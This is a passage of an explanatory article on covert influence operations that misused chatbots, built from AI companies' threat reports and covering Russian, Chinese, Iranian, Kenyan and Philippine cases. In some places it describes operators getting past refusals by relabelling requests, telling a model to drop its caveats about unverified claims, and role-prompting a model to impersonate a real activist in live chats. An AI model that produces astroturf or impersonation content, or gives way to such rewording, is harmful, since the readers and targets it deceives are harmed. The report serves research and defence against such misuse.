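# Influence operations that use creative pretexts to generate content with chatbots

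## What is a covert influence operation, and what can a chatbot do for it?

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, exile movements and private firms working for clients all run such operations. They are older than the internet, but their use of chatbots is recent. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models and write text in answer to a typed request. An operator (the person who runs an operation and types the requests) can ask for a newspaper article, a batch of short comments or the biography of an invented person. Most public knowledge of this misuse comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they found and stopped on their own services.

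Definitions of covert influence operations vary a little. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020) includes any effort to influence public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines them as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by actors who conceal their identity or intentions, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses almost the same wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines them more loosely as efforts to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically" with a hidden origin or sponsor, so secrecy is usual but not strictly required.

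None of the three requires the content to be false. Nimmo uses a separate word, "disinformation", for deliberately spreading falsehoods. When Russian military intelligence leaked thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016, it used a fake "hacktivist" to offer them to journalists, but the emails were real. The people running an operation may therefore want entirely accurate text from a chatbot.

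Hidden authorship also separates an influence operation from open propaganda. In April 2017 the Russian television channel Zvezda falsely claimed that a Russian aircraft had disabled an American cruiser by jamming it, but the channel was openly state-owned. By contrast, according to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce scripts and posts for a radio station in Bangui, and the material passed as the work of Central African journalists.

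Political marketing is harder to tell apart from an influence operation because campaign consultants also study districts, test slogans and write in other people's voices. The difference is whether the public can find out who is speaking and who pays. Astroturfing, which means making a directed campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people, hides this information, so it counts as covert even if every argument in it is respectable. The kind of firm involved doesn't settle whether its work is covert, since Anthropic found two operations inside working advertising or marketing businesses that also served ordinary customers.

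Fraud uses many of the same methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker, which foreign propagandists also want. But scammers want the victim's money, while propagandists want to influence the reader's opinion or vote, so Anthropic treats scams as a separate area of harm. A profit motive alone does not make an operation a fraud. In influence-as-a-service, a private firm sells covert influence to clients and makes its money from them, not from readers.

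### The work, step by step

The people running a covert influence operation have to choose a target, invent personas, write and translate posts, publish and amplify them, and report to a client or superior. A language model can take over some of these jobs almost entirely and others hardly at all.

When an operation chooses a target, people set the political aim and use the model to read and sort information. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Spamouflage, a Chinese network, had used the company's models to research public activity on social media. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a far more ambitious case, in which a platform built with Claude and linked to an Istanbul technology company used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies.

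Personas, the invented or impersonated people under whose names content appears, are easier to create, and invented ones need no research. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes an operation called "A2Z" that used ChatGPT to write biographies for its social media accounts. It also describes a spam network called "Bet Bot" that used AI-generated profile pictures on its fake accounts.

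Chatbots most plainly replace human labour in writing and translating. The five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report used the company's models for comments, long articles and headlines, and produced more text with fewer language errors than their staff could have managed alone. One of them, the Russian operation Doppelganger, generated comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish. Older operations needed a writer and then a translator, but a chatbot can do both jobs at once. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably working from China, who typed their requests in Simplified Chinese and got back posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Much of the reported work was simpler, such as proofreading text that a person had already written.

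Posting requires accounts, email addresses and an internet connection that does not reveal the operator, none of which a text generator supplies. In October 2024 OpenAI placed most misuse of its models in an intermediate phase, after the operators had acquired such basics and before they released anything to the public. That description is now somewhat out of date, because operators also use models to build the software that runs their accounts. As early as the spring of 2024, a Russian operation was using ChatGPT to debug the code of a bot that it ran on Telegram, a messaging service. The operators of the Malaysian platform went much further and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the dashboards from which they managed about a thousand fake accounts. Each account had a warm-up routine to make it look established before use.

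A model can do only part of the work of amplification. Some of the networks that OpenAI stopped in 2024 generated replies to their own posts, which looks like a conversation even when no outsider takes part. A model can also draft requests for real people to spread the material, but it can't make them agree. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to write pitches to real news outlets, where editors still decided whether to publish.

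The last job is paperwork, which operators readily give to chatbots. The accounts in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) had ChatGPT edit work reports as well as the comments and cartoons they wanted for the public. According to CNA, the operators of a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 asked the model to help them find incidents in the target countries that they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The operator in Bangui also used Claude to manage staff, including for job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal procedure, and scores that ranked the station's writers. Anthropic says this work would otherwise need a staffed office.

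### Who is deceived, and when

Someone running an influence operation who asks a chatbot for a comment by a worried mother in Ohio knows that the mother doesn't exist. She is an agreed fiction within the conversation, so nobody there is deceived about her. Public worry about chatbots often concerns a different problem, that users may believe a wrong answer.

The deception begins with publication. The same comment would be harmless in a novel, where readers know it is fiction, and useful as an example in a training course for content moderators. When it is posted on a social network under a woman's name and photograph, it appears to come from a neighbour, and readers may trust it as they would a neighbour. The text is identical in all three cases. The deception comes from the account and the byline, which the operator adds outside the chatbot.

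The operator may well hide from the chatbot how the text will be used. Sometimes the operator gives a pretext, a false or misleading purpose or role that makes the request look legitimate. At other times, the operator leaves the purpose unstated, for example by pasting in an article and asking for a French version without mentioning where it will appear. This need not involve lying to the chatbot, and the request looks exactly like one from an honest translator.

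Making a chatbot more truthful towards its user therefore gives limited protection to anyone else. In a case Anthropic reports, tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged certain claims as unverified, and the operator then told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Removing the caveats meant that the warning reached only the operator, who did not need it, and none of the readers who did.

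Readers are the main third parties these operations deceive, but not the only ones. The Russian operation of October 2026 ran a fake think-tank in Latin America. According to evidence from OpenAI quoted by CNA, its local employees did their research in good faith and did not know whom they worked for. The editors who accepted the Iranian articles were deceived about who wrote them. Operators also deceive their own superiors when they report other people's successes as their own.

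### What the AI companies see, and since when they have reported it

Once an operation's posts are circulating, a social network can see which accounts act together and who responds, but not the requests that produced the posts. An AI company sees the requests, the drafts and sometimes the planning documents, often before anything is public. Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once it goes live, and then depends on open-source research, other companies' data and the press. An AI company may also see only part of the drafting, because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, operators may use different companies' models at different points in their work.

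The two views are most useful together. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of web domains that it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035. (Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with varying degrees of confidence.) OpenAI used this information to find a group of ChatGPT accounts, and discovered that the same people were also writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before.

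Lately, AI companies have been doing more of the monitoring for disinformation, and social platforms less. *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* (Myers, 2026) describes an OpenAI election centre, opened on 29 October 2026, where staff examine automatically flagged prompts around the clock, and a similar "war room" at Anthropic. Over the preceding years, Meta and other social platforms had cut back the teams that police election disinformation.

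Most of the evidence comes from reports published by four companies. Microsoft's reports go back to 2023. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI made their first joint disclosure about state-linked users of language models, and Microsoft proposed a catalogue of the ways hackers use such models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance Misuse* (2025) dates the start of OpenAI's public threat reporting to that month. On 30 May 2024, OpenAI published a report devoted to influence operations, which Michigan Public (2024) described as the company's first of its kind. It covered two operations from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by a commercial firm in Israel.

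Google, which prefers the term "information operation", began reporting on this misuse in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. It has since published a recurring tracker, including Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) in November 2025 and *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in May 2026. Another edition came out on 16 November 2026; the findings that ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported from it concern cyberattacks. Anthropic's series began in March 2025 with a single influence-as-a-service network. By September 2026, one report covered nine influence cases, which the company presents as its most notable finds rather than as typical misuse.

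OpenAI has published most often on this subject. It released a general report in February 2026, one in June on Chinese-linked campaigns about American AI policy, and one in August on a Russian campaign to promote a self-described "expert community". On 8 October it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers the fake think-tank and the Iranian articles. All of these are companies' accounts of their own services and have the limits of such accounts.

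### The Breakout Scale

Both OpenAI and Anthropic grade operations on a scale that Ben Nimmo designed in 2020, when he led investigations at Graphika, a New York firm that analyses social networks. He wanted a measure that investigators could apply while an operation was still running. View counts were inadequate for this. News outlets had reported that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" in St Petersburg, but that figure left out every other platform and did not show how often each user saw the posts or how they reacted to them. Measuring changes in opinion directly would take repeated polling, and outsiders seldom know what change the operators wanted.

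Nimmo therefore sorts operations into six categories by how their message spreads. The insertion point is the place or community where the operators plant the message. A breakout moment occurs when people there carry it, of their own accord, to a new audience.

| Category | What the message has done | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stayed on one platform, within the community where operators planted it | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017: 15,000 tweets within minutes, then silence within a couple of hours |
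| Two | Either reached new communities on a single platform, or appeared on several platforms without breaking out on any | For the first, the Internet Research Agency's Instagram accounts in 2019; for the second, Spamouflage |
| Three | Broken out into new communities on several platforms, but not yet into the mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories before the press covered them |
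| Four | Crossed into the mainstream media, as a report or an embedded post | An Iranian fake website whose story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Gained a celebrity or politician who repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, "fake" |
| Six | Led to a policy response or other concrete action, or carried a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

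A grade describes an operation at one point in time. The Internet Research Agency had accounts on several platforms and little breakout in 2014, reached the top of the scale in 2016, and by October 2019 had only a limited following on one platform. Operations seldom stay in Category Three, because a story that spreads that far on its own tends to attract reporters.

Category Two includes both an operation with real followers on Instagram and one with hundreds of accounts on three platforms but no outside readers, so the number alone doesn't show which kind is meant. When OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that none of its five cases scored above a two, it specified that it meant the second kind, with activity on several platforms but no breakout into authentic communities.

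The upper grades call for similar caution. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring firearms, which puts the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo defends the grade by arguing that an investigator who had found the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent. Hostile coverage can also raise a grade, because it brings the message to new people. The scale therefore indicates potential impact and, indirectly, reach (how many real people saw the content), but not whether those people believed it.

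It is also better suited to operations that seek to go viral than to others, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026). One of Anthropic's cases suggests why. Operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. An operation like that can succeed by influencing only a handful of people, and it will score lower the better it stays hidden from everyone else.

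## What do operators tell the chatbot they are doing?

In the influence cases that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described, operators usually asked for a translation, a headline or a batch of comments without saying why they wanted it. Several said openly what the work was for. Operators rarely invented a purpose, and none in the cases below claimed to be writing a novel, a film script or a game.

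A pretext is a false reason for a request, so deceiving the public or giving instructions about content does not by itself count as one. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, probably Chinese, who specified that comments and images criticising American tariffs should include only President Trump, not Xi Jinping. The instruction reveals the operators' politics but contains no false reason for the request.

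Companies usually summarise prompts rather than print them, which limits what outsiders can conclude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) lists the tasks that fifteen groups gave to Gemini but does not describe how anyone justified them. In the table below, "unstated purpose" means that the company reported no explanation, though the operator may have given one.

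| Frame | Case | What operators asked for | What they told the model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or role-play | Network aligned with the MEK, an Iranian exile group | Messages in the name of a real activist | A false role: that it was the activist | Anthropic |
| Fiction or role-play | "Deadshot", United Arab Emirates | Briefings and testimony from a standing persona | The real mission | Anthropic |
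| Marketing or public relations | Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | That the posts must look spontaneous | Anthropic |
| Marketing or public relations | "High Five", Philippines | Short comments and sales pitches | The real aim: to flood comment sections | OpenAI |
| Translation, editing and localisation | Eight Iran-linked groups | Translations, rewrites and headlines | Unstated purpose | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
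| Translation, editing and localisation | Four Russia-linked groups | Research, translations and new titles | Unstated purpose | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Translation, editing and localisation | "Helgoland Bite", Russia | German articles, comments and translated messages | Unstated purpose | OpenAI |
| Research, journalism or defence | Three China-linked groups | Research on politics and social platforms | Unstated purpose | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
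| Research, journalism or defence | "VAGue Focus", China | Posts and biographies for supposed journalists | That the news outlet was a cover | OpenAI |
| Research, journalism or defence | Radio station in Bangui | Rules for scoring staff | A stated pretext: neutral names for political criteria | Anthropic |
| Research, journalism or defence | Malaysian election platform | Software to run fake accounts | A pretext of defence against disinformation, perhaps aimed only at outsiders | Anthropic |
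| No cover | "Sneer Review", China | Comments and a performance review | One user claimed to work for the Propaganda Department | OpenAI |
| No cover | "Tech and Tariffs", China | Comments and cartoons | Unstated purpose | OpenAI |
| No cover | Three Iranian institutions | Campaign plans and manuals | Their own institutions and roles | Anthropic |
| No cover | Fabricated news in Bangladesh | Headlines and stories in fixed batches | Called it "fake news", at least in internal notes | Anthropic |

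The clearest pretext in the table concerns office paperwork. The operator in Bangui had Claude write rules for scoring a radio station's staff, and Claude flagged the weight they gave to politics. According to Anthropic, the operator then relabelled the political part in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The people behind the Malaysian platform also softened their wording after a refusal. Both pretexts followed an objection, which may explain why pretexts are so uncommon, since an operator whose plain request succeeds doesn't need one. The clearest pretexts that Google Threat Intelligence Group has documented came from hackers, not influence operators, after Gemini had refused their plain requests.

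### Role-play without fiction

People often ask chatbots to play a role, such as a job interviewer or a shopkeeper in Lisbon, so that they can practise interviews or their Portuguese. Companies also give the chatbots on their websites a name and a personality. Writing in someone else's voice is common too, and speechwriters and ghostwriters do it for a living. A request to write as a particular person therefore gives little reason to suspect misuse.

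The most elaborate use of a role comes from a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. At least four people in the network worked for official media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the group's political front. Anthropic found that they shared "Viktor", an AI agent built on Claude that could carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Each workspace had memory files that lasted between sessions, where members kept lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One member added the MEK's founding doctrine for others to reuse. With these files, the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

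To impersonate the activist, an operator had Claude clone the activist's personal Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now that person. The operator also had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up breaking news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

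The network used the conversations to gather information as well as to persuade. It analysed 51,944 archived messages from them and wrote psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people in the country by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to each group.

To promote a ten-point plan by Maryam Rajavi, the council's president, the network also made a talking avatar for each article. The avatars spoke Persian and looked like average Iranians, and the operators hid that a computer had generated them. On Instagram, groups of accounts posted on a common schedule and at first avoided naming the MEK, so that the material looked like unaffiliated news. Much of the output replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance,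 Freedom".

Anthropic considers it likely that the operators were tasked centrally, but could not verify how far this went. The same playbook appeared in every workspace, a committee approved content, and members repeatedly wrote "per our contract" and mentioned the MEK's leaders. However, the operators shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordinating with one another. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale and could not confirm how much genuine engagement the amplifying accounts drew.

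It is debatable whether the activist's role counts as a pretext. The statement was false, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the man had agreed to it. But a model needs an identity to write in the first person, so the role was useful even if there was no safeguard to get past. Anthropic does not report that the model had refused a plainer request. An assistant that answers messages in its owner's style is also a legitimate product, and a model that sees only one incoming message cannot tell the owner from an impostor. The rest of the work was much less ambiguous to anyone who could read the whole workspace, which included rules for evading detection and profiles of people inside Iran.

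Other reported roles did even less to hide the operator's purpose. The Emirati operator's "Deadshot" persona came with a doctrine file that stated the campaign's real goal. In a case that Anthropic classes as surveillance, a Chinese operator trying to recruit informants in Syria had Claude play an Arabic-speaking "expert" consultant. This role made the purpose of the request more obvious, because the consultant's job was to check the operator's deceptive messages for dialect, military terms and their likely effect on the target.

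Among these cases, political satire is the closest to creative writing. According to The National CIO Review's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups*, Google observed actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini to produce it. An operator who asks for a satirical piece is describing the product accurately. The request would be a pretext only if the operator falsely claimed where the piece would appear or who would sign it.

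These operators may have little use for a fictional frame. Someone who wants fifty comments about electricity prices can ask for them directly, and putting them in a short story would only add text to cut out afterwards. Another possibility is that companies have seen such prompts but prefer not to describe them, because a detailed account would show other people what to try. There is much more published evidence of propagandists typing ordinary work requests than of them tricking chatbots with stories, as is popularly imagined.

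### Marketing requests from people who do marketing

Anthropic's Kenyan case shows that political astroturfing can closely resemble routine advertising. A single operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into exactly 50 posts, with character counts and formatting for several platforms. In several sessions, Claude put the posts in a small interactive panel from which the operator could copy them all at once. Often the operator had already drafted 50 topics and tweets and wanted Claude only to refine them and make them sound human. The operator chose the political message beforehand, and Anthropic concluded that Claude was mainly useful for producing posts in volume and making them seem authentic.

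Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices, and carried hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 general election, and attacked two of the government's rivals by name, the politician Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta.

The same operator also worked for Kenyan shops, under the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", and reused the political template word for word. In one job, Claude turned a promotional broadcast into a series of seemingly unprompted tweets, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic sees this as part of a common pattern in Kenya, in which agencies pay local influencers to manipulate what people are talking about.

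Operators do not have to invent a marketing pretext, because advertising agencies routinely write short, upbeat posts in bulk. A model that helps agencies will have produced many such posts, and a request to promote a cabinet minister takes the same form as a request to promote a supermarket. The text is also lawful, since anyone may praise a minister for holding down electricity bills or predict that a coalition will collapse. The finished posts do not show how many accounts will publish them or who is paying.

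The operator did, however, explicitly tell Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comment and not like a coordinated campaign. Copywriters often ask for a natural tone, but this request went further. The retail work was also deceptive, because shoppers who read the "organic" tweets could not tell that they were advertisements. The Kenyan case is weak evidence for marketing as a cover story, because the operator really does seem to have been a marketer and stated the deceptive part of the job in the prompt.

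Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. The tone and hashtags make a link to the ruling coalition plausible, but Anthropic has not identified the client. It investigated after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Anthropic graded the operation Category One because the posts circulated among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform and, in its judgement, reached no real audience.

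A firm in the Philippines was just as direct. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) connects a set of ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing company. The users had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies, then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long. They also generated sales pitches for the covert campaign and a smaller amount of ordinary marketing material. They said in their prompts that the Facebook comments were meant to inundate the comment sections under news reports. The company had no need for a false pretext because public relations was its real business.

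### Translation, editing and localisation

In October 2025, OpenAI described a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context, and gave translation as the first example. Because of this ambiguity, OpenAI looks for patterns in what an account does over time instead of judging each exchange alone.

Google's January 2025 study is the fullest account of this kind of work. Its analysts examined what groups they already tracked had typed into Gemini, both by reading the prompts themselves and with the help of a language model. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the company did the research during 2024. The study found fifteen groups that ran influence operations: eight linked to Iran, three to China and four to Russia.

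Iran accounted for three quarters of the prompts. FDD's *America’s Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), a brief from a Washington think-tank, restated this as three quarters of all "cases", which is easy to misread. Google counted prompts, so a request for a synonym counts as much as a request for a whole article. The share shows who used Gemini most, but Chinese and Russian groups may have used other companies' models, so it can't show who published most or who relied most on AI in general.

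The Iranian groups asked Gemini for the kind of help a small multilingual newsroom might need. They had it translate texts about the Iranian election, human rights, international law and Islam into Farsi, along with news about the American economy and government, sometimes in a specified tone. They also asked for Farsi idioms and proverbs in foreign languages, a French headline that would draw people in, and explanations of what particular phrases meant in context. Google Threat Intelligence Group connects these requests to the groups' habit of mixing original material with borrowed articles.

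Much of the Iranian groups' work with Gemini was copy-editing. They had it proofread texts, paraphrase a passage on improvements in Iran's export economy, and rewrite articles on Islam and Iraq in different styles. They also asked for a text that would read as if a native English speaker had written it, and for existing material on immigration and crime to be rewritten in a particular tone. To reach more readers, they requested search-friendly titles, as well as hashtags and catchy video titles in English and Farsi. A few requests were openly political. The groups asked for a report critical of Bahrain, criticism of a government minister for his failures, and an explanation of how a popular American television programme spread harmful stereotypes. The only visual identity request Google lists is for a logo.

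Chinese groups asked mainly for research. A pro-China network that Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE made about three quarters of the Chinese requests. It compared the features of social media platforms and looked up current events, particularly in the United States and Taiwan. Across the three groups, operators researched Taiwanese politicians and their actions towards China, American politicians' attitudes to China, and foreign press coverage of the country. They also translated and summarised texts between Chinese and other languages. They asked for writing less often, but those requests included articles about AI and social movements, a summary of a film trailer about a Chinese dissident, and a company profile for a media firm. Google classes the company profile as persona creation, and the firm may well have been invented.

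A group that Google calls KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which has links to a Russian consulting firm that works with the government, produced half of the Russian groups' activity on Gemini. About 40 per cent came from people associated with state-sponsored organisations that the late businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin used to control. The Doppelganger operation also used Gemini. Most requests were for general research, on subjects from the war in Ukraine to the subscription plans of online services. The groups also translated texts to and from Russian, rewrote article titles to attract more attention, planned content for different platforms and regions, drafted a proposal for a social media agency and brainstormed a public relations campaign. Several questions were about building chatbots and working with language models, and Google thinks the groups may have been interested in AI systems that they would control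 themselves.

None of the three lists includes a cover story. That fits the idea that translation and editing seldom need one, although a list of tasks would probably omit a false explanation even if an operator had typed one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 findings show the same pattern, again describing research, content creation and translation, along with attempts to build tools to automate parts of the work. The group had not found the resulting articles in public or any evidence that the automation succeeded.

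Operators can also ask for editing in the same words an honest customer would use. An exporter asks the model to make a brochure sound native because mistakes in English put buyers off. An operator who poses as a local makes the same request and receives the same corrections, but wants them because mistakes are a clue to where the writer comes from.

Operators sometimes reveal what they are doing through the text they ask a chatbot to translate. OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from Russia, that produced German-language posts about the 2025 German election for an operation it named "Helgoland Bite". The users also asked for German translations of short Russian texts that looked like chat messages. Some of these appeared to discuss when to post on social media, and others mentioned payments. The users gave no purpose for these translation requests, but operators who use a chatbot for internal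 messages reveal much more to it than those who use it only for propaganda.

### Journalism, research and defence

Influence operations often use fake journalists, but the operators don't always pose as journalists to the chatbot. In a Chinese case from 2025, which OpenAI called "VAGue Focus", operators used a small network of ChatGPT accounts to write posts and biographies for supposed reporters and geopolitical analysts. These people were said to work for "Focus Lens News", presented as an independent European outlet, and for a consultancy called "Visionary Advisory Group". In the material they gave ChatGPT, the operators described both organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence.

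The translations the operators requested supported this description. They had ChatGPT put into English an instruction saying that the consultancy would pay $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, and they also had it translate offers to buy classified documents. OpenAI could not establish whether anyone sent these offers. The operators aimed the pretext of journalism at the researchers and officials they hoped to approach. They gave ChatGPT the same cover story but also told it that the story was a cover.

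Other operators had no need to pretend to be journalists, because they could accurately describe their work as writing or editing news. The people who used Claude to prepare copy for Russian state media edited news for a living, and they included a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese operator had used ChatGPT to write long Spanish news articles disparaging the United States, which mainstream Latin American outlets then published.

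Research requests are even harder to judge. A reporter, a diplomat or a schoolchild might ask what a Taiwanese politician has said about China, and the answer is public information. Such requests also come early in an operation, when there may be no post or fake account to connect them with. Google could recognise DRAGONBRIDGE's questions as part of an influence operation because it already knew who was asking.

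Claiming to fight disinformation would be a more promising pretext, because people who really do that work have to collect false stories, study networks of fake accounts and write examples for training. The only such case in the table is the Malaysian platform, which posed as a provider of defensive intelligence and tools against disinformation. Anthropic does not make clear whether the platform's builders used that description to persuade Claude, to reassure outsiders or both. One ambiguous case does not show that operators commonly use this pretext.

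### Operators who gave no cover

Some users name an employer in their prompts. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that mass-produced comments for TikTok and X in an operation it called "Sneer Review". One user wrote that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI said it had no independent evidence for this, and the user could have been an employee, a contractor or a boastful outsider.

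The same accounts also had ChatGPT draft a performance review that set out in detail how they had established and run the operation. It covered timelines, target platforms and the upkeep of accounts, starting with basic instructions to log into each one and check that it was active. The review is better evidence of what they were doing than an unverified claim about an employer, because OpenAI could see that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures described.

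As far as the published account shows, the "Tech and Tariffs" users never named an employer, but OpenAI (2026) noticed that their prompts repeatedly used terms typical of people in China's public security system. For example, they asked for assessments of the risk that protests and school-bullying incidents posed to public opinion. They also asked for help designing systems to monitor social media.

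Operators have sensible reasons to be this candid. A performance review has to contain the facts of the job, and operators who state their audience and aim will get text closer to what they want. Many of them probably also thought of the chatbot as office software and did not expect anyone to read what they typed. The operator in Bangladesh called his own output fake news and seems not to have been bothered by the label.

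The "Tech and Tariffs" users did hide their locations by connecting through VPNs, and so did the Iranian operators who named their own institutions in conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access by country, so users who appear to be in China or Iran may get no service. These operators had to disguise their location to log in, but they had much less reason to lie about why they wanted a text that the chatbot was willing to write.

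## What have Russian operations used chatbots for?

Russian operations have used chatbots mostly to write up messages that people had already chosen, often in a language those people could not write convincingly. Some operators asked for short comments in the voices of Americans, and others asked for French versions of articles they had drafted in Russian. People working for state news outlets used chatbots as sub-editors to turn raw material into finished copy.

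### A radio station in Bangui

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts on 98.9 FM in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the company. The operation therefore had a working radio station years before chatbots could write for it.

The user Anthropic banned was a Russian speaker in Bangui who produced material for the station every day. The user gave Claude topics and talking points that praised Russia and attacked France, and had it turn them into scripts, posts, graphics and briefings. The user also told Claude to avoid formatting that often marks machine-written text, and exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels so that Claude could imitate their style.

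The station carried the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. The operators also got the material airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a training programme for foreign journalists run by the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya. Listeners could then mistake official Russian material for normal national programming. The operators coordinated the work with the state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS, and with the Russian House in Bangui, a cultural centre that also serves as a political hub.

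Much of Claude's output was unrelated to broadcasting. Besides the scoring and dismissal rules for staff, the operator had it draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and recommend which employees to keep. The operator also kept updated files on opposition politicians, prepared statements for the Russian House's spokespeople, and forged communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry using original design files. Claude refused to name real people as militants. The station already employed writers who could produce news items, but Claude let one Russian speaker script the station's output, grade its staff and handle their contracts.

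Anthropic links the operator to Politology, the influence branch of Wagner and its successor Africa Corps, and judges that the person was Politology's media coordinator in Bangui. It also relays an assessment that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, took control of Politology in late 2023. The identities of the people involved are better supported than the SVR's role, because All Eyes On Wagner and its partner INPACT supplied the original tip and independently confirmed the identities, while Anthropic does not give the evidence for the SVR's role.

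### Copy for Sputnik and RT

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users prepared copy for established Russian state media, alongside professional editors. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition social media posts, and had it write articles in Russian. The articles ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a state news agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, so readers who compared outlets would seem to find independent confirmation. The same user spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

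A contractor with links to Russia used Claude to write up material from Telegram channels in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. A presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo supervised the work. Some of it also went to a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented the Kremlin's line as local commentary. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write television tickers, captions and short headlines, as well as voiceover scripts. The source material came from Russian newswires, the SVR and the defence ministry.

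Most of these are normal newsroom tasks, and much of the copy appeared under an openly Russian outlet's name. The covert parts were the "independent" Telegram channel and the chain of outlets that hid a story's common origin.

A human sub-editor polishes copy and questions its facts, but a model can be told to do only the polishing. The user who told Claude to drop its caveats about unverified claims used it this way.

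Anthropic has high confidence that the copy reached state outlets, and it gives some examples. A post on the Telegram channel Sputnik Moldova 2.0 and one by Sputnik Africa on X matched Claude's text. Headlines on RIA Novosti differed only slightly from Claude's versions, and at least one piece of broadcast copy went on air. These are few matches for newsrooms that publish all day, and Anthropic can't say what share of their output passed through Claude. It also claims that the users reached a scale that would normally require a whole trained team, but it doesn't give a count of articles.

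### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI identified the International Burke Institute (IBI) as the apparent core of a Russian influence operation, after banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. IBI's website, registered in February 2025, gives an address in Israel and describes an "expert community". Unlike Sputnik and RT, IBI did not have a name that readers recognised, so it had to rely on other people's authority.

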